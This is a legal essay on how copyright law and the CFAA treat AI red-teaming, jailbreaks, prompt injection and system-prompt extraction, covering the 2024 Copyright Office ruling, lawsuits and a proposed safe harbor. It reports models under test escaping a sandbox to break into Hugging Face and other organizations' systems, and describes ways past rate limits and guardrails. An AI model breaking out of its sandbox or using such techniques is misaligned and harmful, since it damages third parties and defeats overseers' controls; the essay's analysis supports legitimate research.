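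The council widened the request from bias to "AI trustworthiness research", a term it took from federal guidance. The request's final wording appears in the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a letter summarizing a meeting with the Office that August. It follows the security exemption almost clause by clause, but replaces security flaws with "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs in an AI system". The exemption would have covered both generative and non-generative AI. It also kept the requirement of a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorization, so it seemed to exclude the people whose problems the council was describing.

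Those people were mostly users of commercial chatbots and image generators. The supporters thought technical locks might include account requirements and suspensions, limits on how many requests a user can send, filters on prompts and outputs, and restrictions on what a system reveals. They also gave examples of researchers who had run into these measures.

Reid Southen found that Midjourney, an image generator, would readily produce copyrighted images. Midjourney banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and the company banned those too and kept his subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who knowingly infringe copyright. Computer scientists studying automated jailbreaks left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended their accounts after repeated failed attempts.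 The academics also submitted an open letter in which more than 350 researchers and professionals said that fear of account suspension and legal reprisals was discouraging independent testing.

### The objections

The opponents included app developers and the film, recording, video game and news industries. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), they objected partly to the exemption's breadth. Steven Englund, speaking for those four industries, said that the council's wording reached "any computer under the sun". Because so much software now contains AI, he thought the exemption could cover the locks on video games and the login systems of streaming services.

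Michael Ayers, whose organization licenses the copy protection on Blu-ray discs, asked whether researchers would be allowed to access a player that uses AI to sharpen old films, and perhaps the disc inside it. Harley Geiger, the council's coordinator, called this a brilliant example and said that someone should check whether such a tool treats faces of different races differently. His answer made a good case for the research but probably did not reassure Ayers about encryption.

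Morgan Reed of ACT | The App Association, which represents app developers, agreed that testing for bias was important but thought the Copyright Office was the wrong place to deal with it. He pointed out that a company cannot tell an unannounced red-teamer from a malicious hacker, so it has good reason to block the email address and credit card of anyone who attacks its system. Geiger replied that companies could still do so. The exemption would protect a researcher from a claim under section 1201 but would not entitle her to an account.

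That reply answered Reed but conceded much to Englund, who argued that the Office, which has no authority over contracts, could not help if researchers were abandoning projects because they feared breaking a company's terms of service.

Kevin Li, NTIA's representative at the hearing, asked both sides whether using a jailbreak prompt to extract information about an AI system would violate section 1201. David Taylor, counsel for the body that licenses DVD encryption, said no. He compared a jailbreak to a cheat in a video game, which changes how the program behaves without breaking into it. Ayers doubted that it would be a violation, and Englund thought there was too little evidence to say. Geiger argued that it would be a violation if the information was a protected work and a guardrail was blocking access to it. He added that the opponents and the Office should say so in writing if they disagreed.

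The two sides had in effect swapped their usual positions. Advocates for researchers were arguing that common research techniques might be illegal, while lawyers for copyright owners were arguing that they probably were not. Nobody needs an exemption for something the law already allows, so petitioners more or less have to argue that what they want to do might be illegal.

### The Justice Department and NTIA

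The Justice Department section that prosecutes computer crime supported the researchers. It wrote to the Office in April 2024 that the existing exemption covered much security research on AI but might not cover work on bias and other harmful outputs. It recommended clarifying or amending the exemptions to protect both kinds of research. Senator Mark Warner made a similar request in May and asked for clear ways to recognize good faith.

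NTIA (2024) supported an exemption and removed the condition about lawful acquisition or authorization from the council's wording, because most of the research at issue took place without the operator's permission. But it also concluded that several of the supposed access controls did not qualify as such under section 1201. Violating terms of service breaks a promise but does not bypass a technical measure, and a banned user who opens a new account has still obtained that account from the company. NTIA warned that the opposite reading could turn ordinary disputes between websites and their users into section 1201 cases, some of them possibly criminal. It asked the Office to state explicitly which techniques the law covered, and to grant the exemption if it covered any.

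### Why the Register said no

Register Shira Perlmutter began her reasoning in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) by narrowing the class to match the evidence, which was almost entirely about generative AI systems that companies run on their own computers and offer over the internet. The supporters had shown no harm to people testing AI in devices they owned, and their evidence suggested that researchers favored models with downloadable weights because nobody could suspend researchers for testing those models.

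The Register accepted much of the supporters' case. She called the research valuable and thought it likely noninfringing. If it did involve any infringement, she thought all four fair use factors would favor the researchers. But the petition failed on causation, for two separate reasons.

One was companies' control over their own platforms. Even if a researcher held an exemption, a company could suspend their account, limit its use, change a model in the middle of a study or decline to say which model a product runs on. Midjourney, for example, could still have banned Southen a third time. The supporters had cited the paper by Longpre and colleagues, and the Register quoted its concession that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions".

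The other reason was that the techniques probably did not fall under section 1201. The statute protects a technical measure only if, in its ordinary operation, the measure requires a user to apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to a work. Circumventing the measure means decrypting, avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it. The Register applied these definitions to each kind of barrier.

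An account login system is plainly a technical measure of the kind section 1201 protects. But when a researcher signs up again after a ban, or uses her account for forbidden tests, she enters a valid password and the system lets her in as designed. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the user has no authorization. Breaking into the login system would be different, but the exemption's supporters had not proposed that.

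A rate limit requires users not to send too many requests, but it doesn't require them to supply anything. Software that waits longer after each error message complies with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this. The supporters had also mentioned rotating IP addresses so that requests seem to come from different places. The Register thought this was probably also lawful under section 1201, but she had little evidence about it and cited one district court decision on a comparable block.

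**Guardrails.** The Register described three kinds of guardrails: separate programs that screen prompts and outputs, hidden instructions that the system adds to a user's prompt, and training that makes the model less likely to give harmful answers. None of them requires the user to supply anything like a key, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get through. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a guardrail, but she saw no evidence that it disables anything or that the system processes it differently from any other prompt. If the company punishes the user, it does so under its terms of service. She reached the same conclusion about fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen data. Even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, which makes them a poor way to control access.

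The point about the variety of prompts is perhaps the weakest step here, because a filter might control access to one particular text even if the rest of the model is open. The DVD and Blu-ray licensors argued more persuasively that getting past a guardrail gives a user no more access to the underlying copyrighted work than she had before. For example, a model that answers a forbidden question does not give the user access to its code. The Register agreed that the evidence on which works researchers were reaching was thin, but left the question open because she could decide the case without it.

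She was similarly unconvinced that fear of section 1201 was stopping research. The scientists who set Ernie aside had not said that they would have bypassed Baidu's restrictions if the law had been clearer. Southen had finished his project, and Midjourney had not threatened him under section 1201. Other teams had tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without reported trouble. NTIA gave more weight to the researchers' general statements about fear. It argued that breaking a contract may carry a much lighter penalty than violating section 1201, so the statute could deter people whom the contract alone would not. That is reasonable in principle, and abandoned projects seldom leave much evidence. But the petitioners had to prove how much of the fear came from section 1201, and a letter about fear of suspensions and lawsuits in general cannot show this.

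The Register also thought an exemption might do harm. If the Librarian exempted good-faith jailbreaking, people might infer that all other jailbreaking violated section 1201, when it probably did not.

### What remained uncertain

The Register wrote only that section 1201 was "unlikely" to apply to the conduct described to her, and courts do not have to follow her reading. Alger (2024) reported the ruling in firmer terms shortly afterward, in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*. Although Microsoft's later suit over its Azure service concerns allegedly stolen credentials, it shows that an AI company may still invoke the statute.

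NTIA and the Register disagreed most clearly about system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer gives its model. NTIA thought that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt would be circumvention if the developer had trained the model not to reveal it. In that case, the guardrail does protect a particular text, which the developer might own. The Register replied only that jailbreaking as the supporters had described it was unlikely to be covered. She thought jailbreaks that add strings of apparently random characters to a prompt came closest to traditional circumvention, but she doubted that even these would qualify.

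The Register's analysis did not cover AI inside physical devices. Suppose a researcher buys a doorbell camera and breaks its encryption to find out whether it recognizes some faces less accurately than others. The researcher has bypassed an actual access control. The security exemption would cover a search for ways to hijack the camera, but a biased result is not obviously a security flaw. NTIA had asked the Office, as a fallback, to interpret "security flaw or vulnerability" to include at least some biased or harmful outputs. The Register declined because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and she was not sure the evidence would have justified it. She also doubted that an expansion would meet the supporters' concerns, since the conditions on lawful acquisition and authorization would still exclude most people testing chatbots. She was right about those people, but the researcher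 with the doorbell camera meets the conditions and may have the best case for an exemption.

NTIA's proposal to drop the conditions troubled the Register too. She said she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption meant mainly for use on other people's servers. Generating answers costs money, and heavy testing might make companies less willing to offer free or cheap services.

### Why supporters called it a partial win

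The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the reasons for the denial "good news", and HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* largely agreed. HackerOne had supported the petition and sells testing by outside hackers, so it had a commercial interest in telling those hackers that their work was lawful. Its reading is still largely right. Geiger had asked for a written answer on jailbreaks, the council and the academics had repeated the request in their August letter, and the Register responded with eight pages on the subject.

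In some ways the Register's answer is more useful than an exemption would have been. An exemption would have expired in 2027 unless renewed, and researchers relying on it would have had to show that they acted in good faith, tested in a safe environment and used their results properly. They don't have to show any of this if section 1201 does not apply to jailbreak prompts. But the Register's reading also gives them no incentive to test responsibly, because it protects careless or malicious users from section 1201 as fully as careful ones. The *Cox* decision similarly freed internet access providers from liability whether or not they acted against repeat infringers.

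A defendant could have cited an exemption in court as a regulation, whereas the Register's reading is only an argument that a judge may find persuasive. Neither would protect a tester from a suspended account, a contract claim or a charge under the CFAA. The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act, and NTIA later agreed with the Librarian that section 1201 was "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies".

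### The 2027 cycle

The tenth proceeding is now under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office published its notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew meaningful opposition and must go through the full process again. The security-research exemption should continue if the Librarian follows the recommendation.

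The notice groups the requests for new or expanded exemptions, together with the contested one on medical devices, into ten classes. The Office's summary gives the subject of only Class 8, which is repair, so it does not show whether any of the ten covers AI research. First-round comments, in which supporters must present their evidence, are due on December 7, 2026. Opponents' comments are due on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

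A request refused in one cycle can succeed in the next. In 2021 the Register rejected a request to let people bypass digital locks to repair commercial and industrial equipment, because the evidence was too weak. The petitioners returned in 2024 with more evidence, and she recommended an exemption for equipment that shops and restaurants use to prepare food. Supporters of AI research could also try again, but more testimony about banned chatbot accounts would probably fail again. They would do better to find a researcher who has had to break encryption to test an AI system, or who gave up a specific project because section 1201 forbade it.

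## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the 2022 prosecution policy

The Register of Copyrights gave her opinion on jailbreak prompts only under section 1201. A tester who doesn't violate copyright law can still be sued or prosecuted under the CFAA.

### What the act forbids and who can sue

Congress passed the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1984. By some accounts, it did so because President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who nearly starts a nuclear war from his home computer, and asked his advisers whether that could happen. The law was narrow at first but has grown a great deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) lists seven kinds of forbidden conduct, including computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and extortion. The two that matter most to someone testing an AI model are obtaining information through unauthorized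 access and damaging a computer.

The information offense, section 1030(a)(2)(C), applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar explain in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that courts apply it to practically any computer connected to the internet, and that just looking at data probably counts as obtaining it. The damage offense, section 1030(a)(5), has three versions. One punishes anyone who knowingly sends a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage. The other two punish damage that results from intentional access without authorization.

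Private parties as well as prosecutors can bring cases under the Act. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) quotes section 1030(g), which lets "[a]ny person who suffers damage or loss by reason of a violation" bring a civil suit. The plaintiff could therefore be the developer or a stranger whose computers were affected by a test. The loss that counts toward the $5,000 minimum includes the cost of investigation and repair, but the Supreme Court has indicated that it must come from a technological harm. A company whose only injury was an embarrassing news story would therefore have difficulty meeting the minimum.

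Albert and colleagues point out that "intentionally" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act describes the access, so someone who knowingly gets into a system without permission is liable even if she meant to help its owner.

### *Van Buren* and the gates

For years federal courts disagreed about whether a person could "exceed" authorized access just by breaking a rule about how to use it. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, had a valid login to a police database and used it to look up information for a man who was paying him as part of an FBI sting. A court convicted him under the CFAA on the theory that he had permission to search the database only for police work.

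The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three in June 2021. Justice Barrett's opinion describes a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot access a computer, and either can or cannot access a particular area within it, "such as files, folders, or databases". Van Buren could access the database, so his corrupt purpose did not make his access a violation.

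*The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (Kerr, 2021) reads the decision as settling that the CFAA is a trespass law, under which breaking a promise online or violating terms of service is not a crime. Kerr, a law professor, had urged the Court to read the statute narrowly, and the decision went his way. He concedes that the opinion is unclear about what counts as a closed gate. One footnote suggests the test might be authentication, such as a password check. Another leaves open whether limits written only in contracts or policies could count as gates, which is odd because the defendant had violated a policy and won. Kerr proposes that courts separate real barriers from mere speed bumps, based partly on what people generally understand to be private.

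Lower courts have applied the test in defendants' favor. The law firm Proskauer describes a Third Circuit case in which a company called NRA accused two women of hacking its systems. The court found the gates up for both women and remarked that nobody had used code to enter a part of the systems they had no access to.

### Whether a jailbreak gets past a gate

A tester who bypasses a login or uses a stolen one has accessed the system without authorization, whatever she types afterwards. The ordinary case, in which a researcher jailbreaks a public chatbot from her own account, is harder to decide.

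Albert and colleagues find support for both answers in *Van Buren* itself. In some passages the Court speaks of "entering" an area that is off limits. On that reading, a researcher who types into the chat box has not entered such an area, because she never leaves the chat box. They compare her to a thief who tricks someone behind a closed door into revealing a secret, which may be wrong for other reasons but is not burglary. In other passages the Court speaks of *obtaining* information located in an area that is off limits. That reading does not require entry, so if the model or its hidden instructions count as a separate area from the chat box, the researcher may have broken the law by getting material out of it. They use "prompt injection" broadly, for any input that makes a model act against its designer's aims, and conclude that there is a reasonable but not definitive case that it violates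 the act, even when the tester acts in good faith. They support legal protection for researchers, and a finding of serious legal risk helps that cause, but they present the narrower reading fairly.

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, goes further and argues that a guardrail is code separating permitted from forbidden content, and that a user who deliberately defeats it has gone through a closed gate. He mainly compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form to make a site reveal or change records. Lawyers generally accept that SQL injection is illegal. He adds that it makes little difference whether the system had stored the information or composed it in response, and that intent is easy to see when a prompt ends in a string of symbols no ordinary user would type. He would still limit prosecution to a small set of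 dangerous cases, such as prompting a model to write working malware.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the opposite view, that it is "a stretch" to call such prompting hacking. The user has asked a question that the model will answer, although its maker would have preferred it not to, and she has done so without spoofing a password or bypassing a code restriction. It is also a stretch to call it hacking when someone retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, since the developer has already handed over the whole model.

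This second view is more convincing for most jailbreaks. Kilovaty may be right that generated text is information, but the act also requires that the user reach an area that is off limits to her, and it is hard to identify such an area when the text did not exist until she asked for it. The SQL comparison works much better when a prompt extracts existing information that somebody meant to keep private, such as another customer's conversation, personal details memorized from the training data, or the developer's hidden instructions. A researcher who tests for such leaks takes a larger legal risk than one who tests whether a chatbot will write an insult. No appellate court seems to have decided either kind of case.

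The damage offense depends less on gates. Courts generally hold that disclosing information is not damage, so a prompt that merely produces forbidden text should be safe. But in *Pulte Homes* a federal appeals court found that a union had caused damage by flooding a company with so many calls and emails that its staff could not use their own systems properly. Automated red-teaming tools can send many prompts, and a tester who deliberately overloaded a small company's chatbot would have trouble distinguishing that case. Albert and colleagues think that corrupting a model's answers for other users could also count as damage. They suggest a possible First Amendment defense, since a prompt in plain English looks more like speech than a computer virus does, though a court might answer that the prompt functions as a command.

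A tester can also plant instructions in a web page or email and wait for an AI assistant to read them. The law is even less clear here, because the person accessing the model is the assistant's user, who doesn't know the instructions are there. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that this technique falls into a gap in cybercrime law. A researcher can avoid most of the problem by targeting only her own assistant.

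### The Justice Department's promise to decline

In May 2022 the Department of Justice announced that, for the first time, its policy directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The department's *9-48.000*, a section of its manual for federal prosecutors, defines such research as accessing a computer solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The tester must work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and use what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or online services, or of the people who use them. Looking for vulnerabilities in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it security research.

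The department took this wording from the Register of Copyrights' 2021 recommendation on section 1201, and some AI companies have since reused it in their own promises. In its 2024 letter to the Copyright Office, the department raised doubt about whether bias and other harmful outputs are covered. The two definitions are nearly the same, so that doubt also applies to the department's own charging policy. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) describes a voluntary framework meant to include people who study safety and other "unexpected" behavior, but a private framework cannot change what prosecutors do.

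Other parts of the policy probably protect a logged-in tester more than the definition does. Prosecutors may charge a person with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration, not merely a contract, divides the computer into areas and she was unconditionally barred from the area she reached. They may not rely on a breach of the terms of service of a website open to the public, or argue that a user's permission ended automatically when she broke a rule. These limits don't depend on motive or the kind of flaw, so they protect bias researchers as well as security researchers.

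The policy still leaves users exposed in two ways. If the owner expressly revokes permission, for example in a clear cease-and-desist letter that the user receives and understands, the department will treat her as unauthorized from then on. Prosecutors can also cite a technical safeguard, even one that did not work, as evidence that a defendant knew she was in an area she was not allowed to access. A guardrail that refused a request nine times before allowing it might be such evidence, although prosecutors would still have to show that it closed off an area of the computer.

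The policy is also much weaker than a statutory defense like section 512, because the manual expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Even if the computer-crime section advises against a charge, another office in the department can sometimes bring it after informing the Deputy Attorney General, though charges of exceeding authorized access need approval. State prosecutors and companies that sue can ignore the policy. Albert and colleagues note that the department could change it "tomorrow".

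It had apparently not done so by the autumn of 2026. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quoted the section on October 2 as the department's current position, and the manual's text was still dated May 2022. But the political setting has changed. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". A jailbreak is more like breaking into the AI than using it to break into a computer, so the order matters more to people who test what AI agents can break into.

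### Tests that reach other people's computers

Developers also red-team their own models, and in July 2026 this testing led to what looks like a far more serious CFAA problem than any jailbreak. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) with one link to outside software. According to Cohen and colleagues, the models found a vulnerability in that link, reached the open internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, taking about 17,000 actions in under two days. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three organizations after a setup mistake left some test environments connected to the internet.

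OpenAI had permission to attack its own test environment but not to enter Hugging Face's computers, and a developer's consent to a test does not affect a third party's rights. It is less clear whether anyone committed a crime. Cohen and colleagues, who are defense lawyers, think a prosecutor could argue that running such a test with weakened safeguards was reckless. But the provision they cite requires *intentional* access without authorization, with recklessness sufficient only for the resulting damage, and nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who helped write the Justice Department's policy on researchers, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, replied in effect that a company can use this excuse only once, because after seeing its agents do this, it can no longer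 say it did not know they could.

An outside tester who gives an agent a target is in a worse position. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had kept the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon's website. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that when a customer sends the agent to Amazon, the customer is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. By the same reasoning, if a researcher tells an agent to break into a stranger's website to see whether it will refuse, she is the one breaking in. She would do better to have the agent attack a website she built herself.

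### Lawsuits that call prompting a hack

OpenEvidence, which sells an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, brought the most direct cases. In February 2025 it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) also included claims under the CFAA and the DMCA, and for breach of contract and unfair competition. The company alleged dozens of prompt injections designed to make its system reveal how it worked, and called the technique a "type of cyberattack that is uniquely harmful to AI systems". Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of gaining access by impersonating a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida. Pathway argued that the CFAA does not apply to public websites.

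No court decided who was right. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025, after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. It dropped the case without prejudice, so it could sue again, and according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), it planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity.

The Doximity case got further. OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity executives and employees had posed as physicians, using American doctors' identification numbers, and had then used prompt injection to extract confidential information. Doximity denied the allegations and countersued for defamation and false advertising. *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim but kept its CFAA and contract claims, and that Judge Richard Stearns let both companies'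 claims go forward in January 2026. His ruling did not establish that any hacking had occurred. The companies settled in October, while they were still exchanging evidence. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the dispute had grown to include claims of corporate espionage and harassment.

These defendants allegedly used a technique that red-teamers use every day, but almost everything else was different. They were competitors who allegedly wanted to copy the product, and they reported no flaw to anyone. The alleged impersonation matters most legally, because a check on whether the user is a doctor is much more like one of *Van Buren*'s gates than a model's tendency not to discuss its instructions is. A researcher who gave her real name could distinguish the case on that point alone.

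The New York Times's testing of ChatGPT before it sued OpenAI resembled research, since independent testers also want to know whether a model will reproduce published articles. In a February 2024 filing, OpenAI said that the Times had "hacked" ChatGPT using "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use. OpenAI made this argument in its own defense and did not bring a CFAA claim, so the Times did not face damages for it. The accusation did not end the copyright suit, and no court is known to have ruled that the prompts were hacking. The Times was collecting evidence for a lawsuit and could afford lawyers, but a doctoral student who read the accusation might reasonably have wondered whether OpenAI would accuse her of hacking if she ran similar tests.

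No lawsuit against a good-faith AI researcher for prompting a model is publicly known. The nearest precedent that Albert and colleagues offer is a 2008 case that did not involve AI. Students at MIT planned a conference talk about how to ride Boston's subway for free, and the transit authority argued that giving the talk would violate the CFAA's damage provision. The judge indicated at a hearing that this reading was probably wrong, but the parties settled before he could write an opinion. The absence of AI cases is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because companies have threatened security researchers for decades, and a researcher who backs down after a threatening letter leaves no court record.

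### Why contract claims survive

*Van Buren* narrowed the CFAA by distinguishing entering a computer without permission from breaking the rules for using it, which companies had often treated as the same. Contract law covers the second. A company suing for breach must prove an agreement, a broken promise and usually some loss, but it need not prove that the user bypassed an access restriction, caused technological harm or caused $5,000 in losses. If the user agreed to terms that forbid getting around safeguards, a researcher who defeats a CFAA claim by arguing that they only broke the terms of service has more or less admitted the breach.

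In its third suit, OpenEvidence again invoked its terms of service and made allegations similar to those against Pathway. It accused Veracity Health of violating the terms to access the medical system and obtain information from it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the companies settled in autumn 2025.

The remedy for breach of contract is normally much milder than prison, because courts award damages to compensate for losses, and reporting a flaw may cause almost none. But the researcher still has to pay a lawyer, and a court might order her to stop testing.

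A company can also use its contract to put a researcher at risk under the CFAA again, by banning her and telling her in writing that she may not return. This is the kind of express revocation the Justice Department recognizes. Reid Southen, who returned to Midjourney through new accounts after his ban, may therefore have been closer to violating the CFAA than someone who spends a month jailbreaking a chatbot from an account the developer has never closed.

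## The 2024 proposal for a legal and technical safe harbor

A developer can remove several of a tester's risks without waiting for Congress or the courts, because it writes the terms of service and controls the accounts. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues asked the leading AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. The legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and the technical safe harbor would be a promise not to suspend or restrict the accounts of people doing that research. Both would cover studies of biased answers as well as searches for security flaws.

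### The promise not to sue

Longpre and colleagues drafted wording for companies to adopt. It relies on the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, the document that tells outsiders which systems they may test and how to report what they find. If a researcher follows that policy, the company would:

- make no claim under the DMCA that she bypassed technical measures
- treat her research as "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws
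- waive any terms of use that forbid the research, but only for that research
- make it known that she acted in good faith if somebody else takes legal action against her

The waiver matters most to someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from her own account, since breach of contract is probably the claim she would find hardest to defeat. The last commitment is fairly weak. The paper's abstract uses the word "indemnifying", which normally means covering someone's losses, but the draft does not oblige a company to pay a tester's legal costs.

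In return, the researcher would test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. She would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would break the law. She would also avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If a flaw exposed other people's data, she would have to stop, report it at once and delete her copies. Security researchers have worked under rules like these for years.

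"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" gives the most weight to the condition that a company must not have sole discretion to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024 both Meta and Anthropic reserved that discretion. It lets a company withdraw its promise of protection from a researcher it wants to sue. Under the proposal, the researcher would instead have to be able to justify her conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

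A company cannot guarantee that researchers won't be prosecuted, so the 2024 proposal called for governments to protect them separately, by statute or through policies like the Justice Department's.

### The model from social media research

The legal part follows a proposal that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in January 2022 as *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*. Many social media companies forbid automated data collection and research accounts, both of which researchers need to find out what a platform shows to different people. In 2020 Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to two New York University researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, whose browser plug-in collected the advertisements that Facebook showed to consenting users. When they refused to disable it, Facebook suspended their accounts, which also cut them off from the tools it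 offers to researchers. The Knight Institute represented them in the dispute, so its proposal did not come from a neutral party.

The institute first sought a voluntary commitment, asking Facebook in 2018 to add an exception for public-interest research to its terms. Facebook considered the request for months and then refused, saying that it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones.

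The institute then drafted a bill that would block both civil claims and criminal liability. To qualify, a project would have to aim to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and the researcher could use the data only for that purpose. She would also have to protect users' privacy, avoid misleading them through research accounts, keep the data away from government agencies, and not materially burden the platform's operation. The Federal Trade Commission would set the details by regulation.

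The bill would protect projects that met its conditions, rather than a particular class of people. The institute chose this approach because people without formal credentials do much of the useful work, and because it is notoriously hard to define a journalist. Researchers would not need approval in advance. They would judge for themselves whether their projects met the conditions, and would have to prove it in court if a platform sued. Platforms could keep their technical barriers and build new ones, but they could not sue a qualifying researcher for getting past them.

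In answer to Facebook, the institute pointed out that the law already separates good uses of sensitive information from bad ones, for example by allowing medical research on health records. Longpre and colleagues give a related answer to the worry that malicious users would pose as researchers. They argue that an impostor would gain little, because to be protected he would have to show afterwards that he had reported the flaw, kept it confidential and harmed nobody.

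That is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court has months to decide and can examine the tester's records. But a company deciding whether to block an account may have only the prompts as evidence, and a researcher's prompts can be identical to a criminal's. Morgan Reed made much the same point at the Copyright Office's hearing on section 1201. The Knight Institute largely avoided the problem by letting platforms keep blocking people. Longpre and colleagues could not do this because, unlike most social media posts, a chatbot's answers are not public, so a researcher without an account cannot study them.

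### Vetting researchers and hearing appeals

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways of protecting accounts. In one, companies let universities, nonprofits or government bodies choose the researchers. Each organization would vet its own people, give them access through its own API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software to the company), and be responsible for any misuse of those keys. Longpre and colleagues propose starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US program through which companies and agencies share computing resources with researchers. As a precedent, they cite the University of Michigan's role as the intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

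Having universities vet researchers would give the company a known institution to complain to, and would give university lawyers, who already tend to be cautious about unsettled law, another reason to say no. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* acknowledges that a company could undermine the arrangement by choosing very few partners or excluding its critics.

The other way is to let researchers register their plans and appeal if the company suspends their accounts. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot gives more dangerous medical advice in Yoruba than in English. Before starting, she files a form with her name, API key, university, fellow investigators, topic and timeline. She also lists the sensitive subjects where she expects to break the usage policy.

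Three weeks later the company's software flags her account. The company could suspend an unregistered user immediately, but because she registered, it first checks whether a recognized institution employs or enrolls her, whether her violations match the plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure policy, for instance by publishing early. If she passes these checks but the company is still worried, it can suspend the account and send its reasons to her supervisor or university. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, under published criteria and a fair time limit such as 30 days.

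The procedure would stop most impostors because they would need a university's backing and would have to announce themselves in advance. But it largely gives up the Knight Institute's principle that protection should depend on the project rather than the researcher's credentials. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, is the only one of the 23 authors listed without an institution. He would apparently fail the first check unless a nonprofit agreed to sponsor him. A researcher would also have to tell the company in advance which embarrassing flaw she hoped to find.

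A 2025 Stanford HAI brief, which shares several authors with the 2024 paper, accepts that someone has to review exemptions from enforcement, either beforehand or when a researcher complains of an unfair suspension. It argues that credible outside reviewers would make this manageable at scale. Neither document tests that prediction, and the 2024 paper says the trade-off with misuse needs more empirical study. The paper also notes that companies will worry about trade secrets and sensitive data as more people get access, and that its proposal addresses only US law.

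### Seven developers in early 2024

To show that researchers needed these commitments, Longpre and colleagues compared the public policies of seven developers on eight points. They checked whether each developer offered a public API, deeper access to its model, a program for researchers, bounties for security flaws and a legal safe harbor. They also checked whether it explained how it enforced its rules, gave reasons when it acted against a user and heard appeals.

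| Developer and system | Protection beyond security research | Explains enforcement | Gives reasons | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Some, for research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | None | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | None | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | None, apart from privacy flaws | No | No | No |
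| Midjourney, version 6 | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | Permission to run adversarial tests, but no legal promise | No | No | No |

OpenAI added a protection for safety research in January 2024, after reading an early draft of the proposal. The proposal still describes the protection's scope as ambiguous. It reports that OpenAI did not reply to its authors' email asking how the company's usage policy treated research.

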